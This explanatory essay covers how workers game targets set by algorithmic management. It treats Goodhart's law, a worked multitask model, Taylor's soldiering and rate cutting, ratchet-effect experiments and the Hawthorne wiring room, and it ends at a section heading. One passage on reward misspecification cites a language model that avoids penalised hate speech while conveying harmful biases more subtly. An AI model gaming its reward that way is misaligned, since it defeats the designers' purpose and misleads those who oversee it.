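# How workers game targets set by algorithmic management, and what has kept such targets honest

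## Why a work target can be met while its purpose is missed

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set its pace, measure it, and reward or punish workers, all of which supervisors used to do. It first became common on ride-hailing and delivery platforms and has since spread to warehouses, call centres and offices. The software may use artificial intelligence, such as a trained model that predicts how long a delivery should take, but a simple rule that triggers a bonus at 100 scans an hour also counts.

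Much of this software relies on targets. When an organisation wants something that is hard to observe directly, such as orders that reach customers complete and undamaged, it counts a proxy instead, such as items scanned per hour. A target, also known as a quota, norm or standard, is the level of the proxy that a worker must reach. Most proxies track throughput, the units of work completed per unit of time. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, attributes the preference for speed, throughput and cost to firms' ability to measure them and tie them to efficiency.

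Factory managers were already setting piece rates in the 1880s, long before algorithmic management, and workers were finding ways round them. Software makes work easier to measure, lets a target change from one day to the next, and can leave fewer people in a position to notice a bad one. It therefore matters a good deal whether a workplace has a feedback structure, meaning a standing arrangement for changing a target in response to its effects or to objections.

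### Three degrees of delegation

When managers delegate the least to software, they set the target themselves and use software only to measure progress towards it. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of incentives for adopting AI, describes a company whose headquarters required employees to send 200 queries a month to an AI system, with software keeping count. Headquarters cut the target to 100 when employees reported how much time it took.

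In more automated systems, software computes the target from data, such as last month's average speed on the same shift or the predicted travel time between two addresses. The target may be a number that no person chose, and a supervisor who receives a complaint may be unable to explain it. In the most automated systems, software also enforces the target by paying a bonus, withholding the next task or cancelling a shift, so a worker can be penalized before any manager has looked at the case.

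In practice, software may enforce a target that a manager picked, or compute one that a manager then waives. Distinguishing the manager's role from the software's still matters because somebody has to notice a bad target and have the power to change it, and each step of delegation tends to remove a person who could do both. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. Among those whose firms used algorithmic management tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision went wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

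### How common the practice is

The most detailed evidence for the European Union comes from workers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 member states, carried out in late 2024 and early 2025. The survey asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things managers typically do. A device allocates shifts or rosters for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. About 13% receive automatic points or prizes for meeting targets, 12% appear on an automatic ranking against colleagues, and 10% must follow automated instructions. For 7%, a low rating can automatically cancel a shift. A device sets the speed of work for 5%, and customer ratings affect how work is allocated to 4%.

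None of these eight questions matches the degrees of delegation exactly. The question on device-set speed comes closest to a target that software computes, and the one on shift cancellation comes closest to a target that software enforces, so the heavier degrees of delegation look rarer than automatic rostering. Still, 5% of the EU's workforce is millions of people, and the share varies widely by country. A device sets the pace for 12% of workers in Poland and 1% in Italy and Austria. The percentages also cover only employees, so they leave out the many couriers and drivers who count as self-employed, whose work platforms manage most completely.

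Employers report far higher numbers. In the OECD survey, 90% of American firms had adopted at least one tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Employers' numbers are higher mostly because the survey defined adoption broadly. It counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of 15 tools, including software that only tracks working time, even if the tool affected a small part of its staff. One of the 15 was setting worker targets, which the survey grouped with other evaluation tools, along with rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. Adoption of that group was 90% in the United States, 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

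Prevalence figures also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate European survey, Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 10% of workers said that software decides their working times at least to some extent, less than half the share who told Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues that a device allocates their shifts. The Eurofound survey also found that software monitors the performance of 17% of workers and allocates tasks to 16%. There is less doubt about how the systems are used. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concludes that most current systems assist human managers rather than replace their decisions, and that work often intensifies anyway.

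### Language models as managers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could in principle do a manager's whole job, including choosing the target. There appears to be no study in which a language model sets output targets for paid workers and researchers record how the workers respond. The available evidence comes from research on related questions and some early practice.

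The nearest experiment concerns personal goals. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had 470 people reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three goals, while others received three that a language model had drafted from their reflections. The model's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But two weeks later, 72.8% of the people who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who received the model's. People felt less that the model's goals were their own, which explained part of the difference. It is hard to say how far this carries over to a packing quota, because workers may chase a number that affects their wages whether or not it feels like theirs.

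Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, put 21 language models in the role of a manager who must give a task either to a person or to an AI system. Each model was told how accurate the person and the AI would be and how much the person would enjoy the task. The study also recruited 800 people across two versions of the exercise. In the first version, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to outweigh one point of accuracy in people's choices. Most models also gave enjoyment some weight, but 13 of the 21 differed significantly from people in how much. When the task carried high stakes, it took about 6 points for people, while the choices of 11 models implied a figure above 20, which in this design means choosing accuracy whenever it conflicted with enjoyment. The choices were hypothetical, with no staff and no targets,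 but they suggest that the weight a workplace gives to workers' experience could depend on which model the employer buys. The experimenters also supplied enjoyment as a number, whereas an ordinary workplace would first have to find out how much workers enjoy a task.

The best test of a working AI manager used older techniques rather than a language model. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players had three ten-minute rounds to craft an iron pickaxe, a task the experimenters had fixed in advance. After each round a manager rated each player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents. Players earned an average of 29 cents a round under human managers. They earned 18 cents under a rule-based system that scored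 how quickly they advanced through the steps towards the pickaxe, yet they rated their treatment as no less fair than players with human managers did and stayed as motivated. Under a decision tree trained on ratings of gameplay videos, players earned 11 cents, and both fairness ratings and motivation were lower.

Other studies test the idea of an AI manager more than an actual one. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports workshops in which 23 people imagined AI stand-ins for their managers. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants believed that an AI manager was choosing the best player for a bonus, but the choice was random. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models chose pay schemes for other language models and preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements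 based on trust.

Practice is ahead of the research. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna decides what to sell and at what price. Another of the company's agents hired a man to assemble a gym and paid him ten times the minimum wage, according to the company's own account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*. Agents can also post one-off paid errands for people on an online marketplace. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a count of 303 such postings, about a third of which came through software channels, and notes that there is no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking this kind of labour. The example closest to target-setting is a "Goal Creation Agent" that drafts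 employees' goals in conversation, listed in a catalogue of business software in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026). The benefits listed beside it are the developer's claims.

### Two optimisers and three failures

Objective misspecification is giving an optimiser a goal that leaves out or distorts part of what was wanted. Some of it is unavoidable. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, points out that mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions are hard to measure and so drop out of algorithmic evaluations. These omissions would do limited harm if everyone kept working as before, but a target changes behaviour. The system, or the manager reading its dashboard, adjusts pace, assignments and rewards to raise the measured score, and the worker adjusts effort to raise it too. Neither adjustment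 is aimed at the target's purpose, and the worker may be the only one close enough to the work to see when raising the score doesn't serve that purpose.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual shorthand for this problem. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) gives the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of its examples is the American bank Wells Fargo, which took cross-selling (getting existing customers to buy further products) as a sign of lasting customer relationships and pressed its staff for more of it. The number of products per customer may well have indicated loyalty before then, but the pressure resulted in 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

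As stated, the law covers several different problems. Gaming is raising the measured number without adding the value it stands for, as the bank's staff did. Workers may also hide capacity, holding the number down because good results today will be used to raise tomorrow's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Frederick Taylor fought it in a steelworks in the 1880s. The output counted is real, but it understates what the workers could do. Real output can also come with harm that the target doesn't measure, as when the parcels ship but injuries, resignations and skipped repairs are recorded elsewhere or not at all. An auditor looking for fake entries would catch the gaming but miss the other two problems.

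### The multitask model

The multitask problem, set out by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, is a standard way for economists to analyse how a target can be met while its purpose is missed. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, pay for the measured parts pulls effort towards them. George Baker's later version is linear and simple enough to work through by hand.

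The worker's effort is a list of numbers, a, with one entry for each activity. A second list, f, gives the value to the organisation of a unit of each activity, and a third, g, gives the amount each unit adds to the count used as a proxy for that value. The total value of the work is the dot product f·a, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The proxy is g·a, and the employer pays b for each unit of it, on top of any fixed wage. The burden of effort on the worker is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared entries of a, so each additional unit of an activity is more tiring than the last.

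The worker therefore chooses a to make b(g·a) − ½|a|² as large as possible. Increasing any activity raises the first term at a rate of b times that activity's entry in g, and raises the second at a rate equal to the effort already going into it. The worker stops where the two rates are equal, which gives a = b·g. This formula does not contain f, which represents what the organisation values.

Suppose the activities are speed, care and padding the count (for instance, by scanning the same item twice). Speed and care are valuable but padding is not, so f = (1, 1, 0). The count rises with speed and padding but not with care, so g = (1, 0, 1).

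| Pay per unit of proxy (b) | Effort on speed, care, padding | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Value less cost | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 3 |

Value less cost equals b − b², which peaks at b = 0.5. An employer who knew f would stop there. Software tuned to raise the proxy gets 1, then 2, then 3, and its data don't show where more pressure began to do harm. The value of the work also keeps rising, because people are working faster. The loss is in the effort, half of which goes into padding.

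Who bears that loss depends on whether workers can leave. If they can, total pay has to cover their effort, and at b = 1.5 the employer spends at least 2.25 on work worth 1.5. If they have nowhere better to go, they bear some of the loss through exhaustion or injury, and the employer may still gain. This is why some critics of Amazon's warehouses see the problem as conflicting interests, while others see it as a badly chosen number.

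The example also shows roughly how much better measurement could help. With effort of 1 on speed, 1 on care and none on padding, value less cost would be 1, but the best possible pay rate on this proxy achieves only a quarter of that. In general, the share achieved is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which here is 60 degrees. Checks that remove all padding from the count raise the best result from 0.25 to 0.5. Counting care as well, while leaving the padding in, raises it to about 0.67. Making both changes raises it to 1. Other numbers would give a different ranking, but catching cheats is only part of what is needed.

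A fixed target has much the same effect as a piece rate. Suppose a worker must reach a count of 3 or lose the job. The least tiring way is to get 1.5 from speed and 1.5 from padding, as in the bottom row of the table. The main difference is that the worker has no reason to go above 3.

This simple model assumes that workers take no care unless they are paid for it, but most people take some care unprompted. Holmström and Milgrom's fuller model allows for this. In it, if attention to one activity makes another more tiring, stronger pay for speed leads workers to take less care than they otherwise would. That is an argument for weak incentives, or a flat wage, wherever an important part of the job isn't measured. The simple model also leaves out hidden capacity because it has only one round, and hiding capacity requires at least two, with today's count affecting tomorrow's target.

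### The comparison with machine learning

Engineers who train AI systems have a version of the same problem, which they call reward misspecification. The designer specifies a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system to earn more of it. If the reward omits part of what the designer wanted, training can produce behaviour that scores well but does not serve the designer's purpose. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) draws on economics to treat the reward function as a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal sees the output but not how the agent arrived at it. One of the paper's examples is a language model that avoids the hate speech its contract penalises but conveys harmful biases in subtler ways.

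That part of the comparison between packers and trained systems holds. In the table above, the proxy points partly in the right direction. Light pressure on it brings gains and heavy pressure brings losses, but the score rises throughout. This pattern could describe a trained system as well as a packer, and in both cases whoever applies the pressure may have only the score to go by.

The comparison between workers and AI agents fails because the two differ in what motivates them. Pay motivates workers because they have lives outside the job to spend it on. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents arguably lack this self-interest, on which lawyers and economists have built their incentive schemes, and that the problem with such agents is often competence, whereas with people it is motivation. The effort term, ½|a|², also represents different things in the two cases. A training run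 uses computing time, which the developer pays for and can look up. In a warehouse, the term represents physical strain on workers, which should count when judging whether the target was worth meeting.

Workers can also object, bargain and quit. Resignations can alert managers to a problem with a target, but they do everyone more harm than objections do. Workers often know what a target is for, and can tell a manager that it rewards the wrong thing before the damage shows up in the data. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tried this out in three German manufacturing firms, where workers, managers and works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) agreed on the design of a simulated management system that affected both productivity and job quality. In the OECD's survey, almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives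 about such tools, though the survey did not measure how well the consultation worked.

These responses can correct a target only if people make them. In Dong and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, a rule-based manager cut wages by 40% without provoking the sense of unfairness that a harsh human rating did, perhaps because players did not take a machine's rating as an insult. When a human manager delivered ratings informed by the same system, players' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes and the players could not talk to one another, so the experiment is weak evidence about workers who have months to compare pay slips.

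## Frederick Taylor's steelworks: hiding how fast the work could be done

Frederick Taylor, the engineer who later became the leading advocate of "scientific management", joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878. The machinists there had been on piece rates for several years and had agreed on a pace for every machine, at about a third of what Taylor considered a good day's work. When the company made him a gang boss, they told him they would throw him over the fence if he tried to break their rates.

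Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, describes the next three years as a war. He cut piece prices, fired some of the stubborn men and lowered the wages of others, and trained newcomers who promised to work faster. The older hands pressed the newcomers until they slowed down or quit. Machines began to break, apparently by accident, and the men told the superintendent that Taylor was making them run the machines too hard. The breakages stopped once Taylor made the operator of any broken machine pay part of the repair cost. Output rose, doubling on many machines. But when friends in the shop asked him privately whether they would be better off producing more, he told them that in their place he would resist too, because they would end up working harder for the same wages.

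### Why workers avoided setting records

The machinists were "soldiering", slang for deliberately working below capacity, chiefly to keep the employer from learning how fast the work could be done. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) distinguishes two kinds. Natural soldiering is the inclination to take it easy, which gets worse when everyone receives the same day wage. He timed one energetic labourer who walked to work at three or four miles an hour but slowed to one mile an hour whenever his wheelbarrow was empty, to avoid outdoing a lazy neighbour. Systematic soldiering comes from thinking about what the employer will do next, and Taylor considered it by far the greater evil.

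Practically every employer had a figure in mind for what a given class of worker ought to earn in a day, whether the pay was by the day or by the piece. Employers didn't announce the figure, but workers soon found out roughly what it was. They also learned that once an employer was convinced a man could do more, he would find some way to get it for little or no extra pay. Managers often remembered the work hazily and observed it casually, so their best evidence was a file of the quickest time in which anyone had done each job. Even an employer who felt almost sure that a job could go faster rarely forced the issue without a record to prove it. Every worker therefore had an interest in preventing such a record, and older men taught this to younger ones.

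Some workers held back the output of their machines even when they could have increased it greatly with no extra effort. Similarly, contractors who ran their own crews inside a works would refuse better tools or methods in the middle of a contract, because the price of the next contract would fall in proportion to their profit on the current one.

Rate cutting, which means lowering the pay per piece after workers have raised their output, made it sensible to hide how fast the work could be done. Suppose a shop pays 10 cents a piece and a machinist makes 20 pieces a day, earning $2. If he speeds up to 30, he earns $3 until the employer cuts the rate to 6⅔ cents. He then has to make 30 pieces to earn his old $2, and if he returns to 20 he earns $1.33. If the cut came after 12 working days, he would have gained $12 by speeding up, and he would lose that gain after 18 days at the old pace. The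 new rate also applies to everyone else on the job, including men who could never make 30, which is why workers policed one another's output.

This is the ratchet effect in its simplest form. An employer who pays a fixed wage can produce the same result by raising the daily quota from 20 pieces to 30. Employers lose too, because workers who expect this never produce the 30 pieces. Taylor knew of jobs that workers had kept at a third or a quarter of the possible speed for 10 to 15 years, in some cases while the employer was quite sure of being deceived. A promise not to cut the rate would help both sides if workers believed it, but once there is a record of how fast the work can be done, the employer gains by breaking the promise. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, note that an employer can also get round such a promise by reclassifying the job or giving it to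 new workers at a lower rate.

### Smart and Honest

Two engineers, Henry Towne and Frederick Halsey, had proposed a softer incentive. Under their premium plan, the quickest recorded time for a job became its standard. A worker who beat it was still paid his hourly wage for the time he took, plus a fraction of the wages saved, usually a third. Because the employer kept the rest, he had less reason to cut the rate later.

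Taylor thought this was the best of the ordinary systems, but he saw a flaw in how it set the standard. In his example, two men called Smart and Honest each earn 20 cents an hour and are given a new job that a good worker could do in one hour. Smart takes four hours the first time, and Honest takes an hour and a half. Both eventually get it down to one hour.

| | Smart | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Time that becomes the standard | 4 hours | 1½ hours |
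| Time eventually taken | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Wages saved | 60 cents | 10 cents |
| Premium (one-third of the saving) | 20 cents | 3⅓ cents |
| Total pay for the job | 40 cents | 23⅓ cents |

Taylor gives Honest's premium as 3⅛ cents and his total as 23⅛, apparently a slip, since a third of 10 cents is 3⅓. Either way, Smart earns about 70% more than Honest for the same final speed because he misled his employer at the start. Taylor expected most of the shop to copy Smart. He accepted that the plan reduced soldiering on established jobs if a year or two went by without a cut, but said that soldiering on new jobs was even worse than under ordinary piecework. Any target that a clerk or a program computes from a worker's own past speed has the same weakness.

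### Time study and the differential rate

Taylor's remedy was to stop relying on the workers' records. In a time study, an observer with a stopwatch divides a job into its elements and times each one. For loading pig iron (cast blocks of crude iron, about 92 pounds each), the elements were picking up a block, carrying it on the level, carrying it up a plank to the railway car, throwing it down, and walking back. The observer averages the times of several good workers for each element, adds up the averages, and allows for rest and unavoidable delays. Management then has its own estimate of how long the job should take, so workers gain much less by hiding how fast they can do it.

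That estimate becomes a fixed daily task. Management standardises the tools and conditions, pays the worker generously when he completes the task, and makes sure he loses out when he fails. Taylor said pay had to be 30% to 100% above the average for the trade, depending on the skill and exertion required, and insisted that the increase be permanent.

The differential piece rate was Taylor's most forceful way of paying for a task. He first used it at Midvale in 1884, on a steel forging. Machinists had been turning four or five a day at 50 cents each, but he concluded from time study that ten a day was possible. He set a new rate of 35 cents a piece for a man who turned ten and 25 cents for a man who turned fewer, so turning a tenth piece raised a man's daily pay by $1.25, from $2.25 to $3.50. By Taylor's account, the men who understood the work turned ten almost every day for more than ten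 years, while competitors never averaged more than half that per lathe. The cost of each forging, including wages and machine costs, fell from $1.17 to 69 cents.

The price per piece also fell by 30%. Ten forgings would have paid $5 at the old rate. Unlike an ordinary rate cut, this one came with a 40% rise in the day's pay, from $2.50 to $3.50. The company let the men keep the increase, though they took some persuading that it would. In 1893, during a general reduction in wages, someone mistakenly replaced the differential on this job with a flat 25 cents a piece, and output dropped to between six and eight a day. Taylor called this the best possible demonstration of the differential's value. But the mistake also reduced the pay for ten pieces to $2.50, so the men may simply have been responding to a worse offer.

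A target for speed alone would encourage careless work. Taylor guarded against this most carefully at a factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, where about 120 women and girls inspected steel balls for bicycles. Before pressing for speed, the managers had four trusted inspectors re-examine batches without knowing who had checked them first. Every few days the foreman tested these four by slipping in a batch with a known number of defective balls. The managers then used the differential rate to reward accuracy and piece rates to reward quantity.

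Taylor reports that 35 inspectors came to do the work of 120, with fewer defects getting through. Part of that gain came from replacing slower workers. The record of ten experienced inspectors who stayed throughout gives a fairer comparison. Their daily output rose to 2.42 times its earlier level while their working day fell from ten and a half hours to eight and a half. Pay roughly doubled, to between $6.50 and $9 a week. Better tasks, shorter hours, rest breaks and a ban on talking at work were all introduced within a few months, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In the terms of the multitask model, however, the managers had found a way to measure how carefully the inspectors worked before paying them for speed.

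### The Bethlehem figures and the man called Schmidt

Taylor illustrated what time study could do with the yard of the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where the work was so simple that he thought little else could explain the gains. Between 400 and 600 labourers had been shovelling and carrying raw materials there for $1.15 a day. Over two years, Taylor and his assistants moved nearly all of them to piecework based on time study. In the year to April 1900, the pieceworkers handled 3.56 times as many tons a day as the day workers and earned an average of $1.88. Pay per ton therefore fell by more than half, before counting the cost of the time study, which occupied two trained men throughout the two years.

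Management deliberately set tasks so hard that at most one labourer in five could keep up, and replaced anyone who could not average $1.85 with someone who could. Taylor dismissed concern for the men who left, because other work was easy to find at the time. The high average is therefore partly a result of selection, and is little guide to what the original workforce could have done. Taylor also thought the pace was healthy, but the men who stayed are poor evidence of that, because the yard replaced everyone who fell behind.

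The best-known part of the Bethlehem story is also the least reliable. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a labourer whom Taylor calls Schmidt loads 47½ tons of pig iron on his first day, instead of the usual 12½, while a man with a watch tells him when to lift and when to sit down. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) checked the anecdote against primary sources in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* and concluded that it was wrong. A *Letter to the Editor* in a management-history journal attributes some of the colour to the man who assembled the book's material, who took the story from Taylor's talks and embellished it to make it livelier. Schmidt was based on a real worker, whom the catalogue of the Stevens Archives' *Box 108* calls Henry Knolle in its listing of letters from 1913 and 1914 about his identity.

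Taylor's two accounts also disagree. In the *Principles*, he says he had "not the slightest difficulty" finding enough men for the pig-iron work. In *Shop Management*, he says that for about two months opponents of piecework persuaded or frightened one new man after another into giving it up. The yearly averages do not depend on the story about Schmidt, but they also come from Taylor.

### Whether measurement removes the conflict

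Taylor believed that once workers and managers could both see the quickest time for a job, they would have nothing to fight over, and he said that workers had never gone on strike against him. Accurate times would remove one cause of conflict, because a worker gains nothing by hiding what the manager already knows, but they would leave other causes in place.

Setting the times required judgement. Taylor admitted that the hardest things to decide were how much of the day to allow for rest and how much for delays. Two series of experiments on heavy labour failed to give him a rule. A third led to the conclusion that a first-class man carrying 92-pound blocks could be under load for only 43% of the day. The observer also depended on the workers he timed not to slow down deliberately. In the first series, Taylor paid two labourers double wages, tested them from time to time for soldiering, and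 warned them that he would fire them if they tried to deceive him.

Timing the work also can't determine how to divide the gain. Taylor called the right percentage of extra pay a fact of human nature, which company boards and unions had no business deciding. But he found it by trial and error, by seeing how little extra he could offer before good workers preferred their old speed and pay. That depends heavily on what they could earn elsewhere, so the percentage is a price that workers and employers can bargain over.

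Taylor's system left little room for bargaining. He wrote that its essence was management's entire control of the speed of work, and he thought undivided control produced harmony even when the wrong side had it. He noted with approval that the Bethlehem pieceworkers never complained about rates. In his story of Schmidt, a good worker does as he is told with "no back talk". If the observer had allowed too little rest, a worker could fail or leave, but he had no established way to get the task changed.

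Taylor's claim about strikes appeared in an edition published in 1911, the year workers walked out at the Watertown Arsenal, an army weapons plant in Massachusetts. Army officers had already tried his methods in several arsenals on their own initiative, with almost no resistance, according to the Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020). Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* recounts that the trouble at Watertown began when a foundry worker refused to work against a stopwatch. Unger's student paper on Aitken's history, *Aitken Response* (2005), suggests that the foundrymen may have objected to the time-study man himself, who was neither an officer nor an experienced moulder. The workers brought in their own analyst to support their complaints, and the two sides then argued about their measurements.

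A delegation of arsenal employees told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that their main objection was to being speeded up. He denied any intention of speeding them up, according to a newspaper report, *Management of Arsenals*. A special committee of the House of Representatives held hearings on the Taylor system from October 1911 to February 1912. The campaign spread well beyond the arsenals. In May 1912 the Congressional Record (1912) noted petitions from local unions of carmen and tailors in Trenton, New Jersey, in favour of the "anti-Taylor system bills".

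In a naval appropriations act of August 1916, U.S. Congress (1916) barred the use of the act's money to pay any manager or foreman who timed a government employee's work with a stopwatch. It also barred premiums and bonuses on top of regular wages, "except for suggestions resulting in improvements or economy". The government could therefore still pay workers to reveal the faster methods that soldiering conceals, but it could not time them to discover those methods. The ban protected workers from badly set tasks, but it also deprived managers of an honest way to estimate a fair task.

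Many private employers had adopted the stopwatch without the rest of Taylor's system. The essay collection *A Mental Revolution* gives this piecemeal use as a reason the movement became so unpopular with organised labour. An employer who has accurate times but has made no lasting promise about pay, such as the one Lincoln Electric later gave its workers, can cut rates without waiting for a worker to set an output record.

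### Experimental tests of the ratchet effect

Taylor's evidence for soldiering was his own experience. Better evidence is hard to get in a real workplace, because measuring how much workers hold back requires knowing what they could have produced. Cardella and Depew avoided this problem by having people at Texas Tech University stuff and seal fundraising letters for the alumni association in two ten-minute rounds. A baseline group earned 20 cents a letter in both rounds, however many letters they finished. They had no reason to hold back, so their output showed what people could do.

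In the other main conditions, everyone again earned 20 cents in the first round, but the rate could fall to 10 cents in the second. The limit was 29 letters, which about three-quarters of the baseline group had exceeded. In one condition, each person's rate depended on their own output. In another, people worked in groups of seven, and all seven took the cut if four or more went over the limit. A third used the same group rule but first let the workers talk among themselves for three minutes, with the experimenter out of the room.

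| Condition | People | Average letters, first round | Share making 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no threat of a cut | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on group, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Cut depends on group, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Even the fastest workers could earn more by holding back. Someone able to make 54 letters in the first round and 63 in the second would earn $17.10 by working flat out in both, but $18.40 by stopping at 29 in the first and working flat out at the full rate in the second. When the rate cut depended on their own output, 36% of workers finished with exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with 2% in the baseline.

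When workers under the group rule could not talk, they seem to have left the holding back to others, and on average five in seven went over the limit. Cardella and Depew therefore recommend that firms judge productivity by group. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since three minutes of conversation brought back much of the restriction, even though the workers sat behind screens and could not check whether anyone kept to an agreement. The evidence for the effect of talking is somewhat weaker, because the median fell clearly, from 34 letters to 29, but the difference in averages was only marginally significant.

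Holding back also lowered output in the second round. The baseline group improved with practice to 44.6 letters, while those who had faced an individual cut made 39.8. A lower rate explains little of the gap, because people in a 51-person follow-up still made 43.6 letters when everyone's rate fell to 10 cents regardless of output. Cardella and Depew attribute a loss of at least 9% to missed practice, although some people may have settled into a slower rhythm. If they are right, workers threatened with rate cuts develop less skill and so have less capacity to hide.

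The experiment was much simpler than a steelworks. Its workers knew the exact limit and knew that the cut was certain, while Taylor's machinists had to guess at both. The experiment's workers also had no other employer to go to. In an earlier laboratory study, Charness and colleagues (2011) found that the ratchet effect almost disappeared when either firms or workers had to compete for partners. That fits Taylor's fight with his machinists at Midvale, which began near the end of a long depression, when many machinists could not find work at their trade.

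Field evidence is thin and mixed. Cardella and Depew describe a study by Allen and Lueck (1999) that found little sign of a ratchet in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers, though the contracts may not have varied in a way that would reveal one. Macartney (2016) found dips in pupils' results consistent with teachers holding back to keep future bonus targets within reach, but the study inferred the teachers' effort from test scores. The most direct test is a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer (2015) at a tree-planting firm, where low productivity during a trial period could earn workers a higher piece rate afterwards. The planters slowed down during the trial, as Smart does in Taylor's example.

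## The Hawthorne wiring room and a Chicago machine shop: output limits set by workers

Taylor knew soldiering as a manager trying to stop it. Later evidence came from researchers who sat or worked among the workers doing it. In November 1931 a research team at the Hawthorne Works, a Chicago plant where the Western Electric Company made telephone equipment, moved fourteen men from their department into a separate room with an observer. An interviewer who stayed outside the room talked to the men separately.

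Researchers had run productivity experiments at Hawthorne since 1924. In the earlier ones they changed conditions such as the lighting, rest breaks or pay, and recorded what happened to output. In the Bank Wiring Observation Room they deliberately left conditions alone, although, as Franke and Kaul (1978) point out in *The Hawthorne Experiments*, the observer's presence was itself a change. The study ended in May 1932, when the Depression had left the plant short of work.

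### A day's work in the wiring room

Nine of the men wired banks of terminals for telephone exchanges, three soldered the connections, and two inspected the result. Roethlisberger and Dickson describe the men's work and relationships in *Interemployee Relations* and the neighbouring chapters of *Management and the Worker* (1939). The wiremen considered two finished units, or "equipments", a proper day's work. That meant 6,600 connections for connector switches and 6,000 for selector switches. Management's standard, the "bogey", was 7,312 connections. Men often worked quickly in the morning and eased off in the afternoon, once they could see they would finish their two equipments.

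The pay plan gave the workers a reason to produce more. The company credited the whole department with a fixed sum for each equipment it completed, and divided the total in proportion to each man's hourly rate multiplied by his hours. Suppose three men with hourly rates of 50, 60 and 70 cents work eight hours each, for combined wages of $14.40. If the equipments they complete are worth $18, they each receive 25% more than their hourly rate. Each man's hourly rate depended partly on his output record.

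Under this plan, a fast worker raised his colleagues' pay, at least for that week. If one man in a department of a hundred raised his output by 10%, he would add about 0.1% to everyone's earnings, including his own. He had little reason to work faster for so small a gain, but the plan gave his colleagues no reason to stop him. Since they did try to stop fast workers, they must have thought that high output threatened something worth more to them than the bonus.

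The men in the wiring room called a man who produced too much a "rate-buster", and one who produced too little a "chiseler", because he was living off the others' work. Fast workers also got nicknames such as "Speed King". A man could show disapproval by "binging" an offender, which meant hitting him on the upper arm as hard as possible, and the offender was entitled to hit back. The men also despised a "squealer", who told a supervisor anything that could hurt a colleague. They expected an inspector not to act as if he had authority over them.

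The wiremen smoothed their production reports too. Each man told the group chief, the lowest-level supervisor, how much he had completed that day. The observer's own counts showed that actual output varied much more than reported output. A man who had wired 7,000 connections on Monday and 6,200 on Tuesday could report 6,600 for both days. This left the total unchanged but protected him from being asked why he couldn't do 7,000 every day, or what had gone wrong on Tuesday.

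Men also claimed allowances for time lost through causes beyond their control, such as defective wire or a delay in soldering. The clerks left this time out when calculating hourly output, so a man who overstated it looked more efficient. The group chief knew about much of this and let it pass. He had to work with the men every day, and a steady record suited him too.

Ability explained little about who produced most. The slowest wireman came first in the researchers' intelligence test and third in their dexterity test. Output corresponded better to the two cliques in the room, one mainly at the front and the other at the back. Homans, in *The Internal System*, traces the cliques partly to the work. The connector wiremen felt that their jobs were somehow better than those of the selector wiremen, although the tasks were much alike. The front clique looked down on the back clique, which produced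 less, perhaps partly to annoy them.

### Who broke the limit

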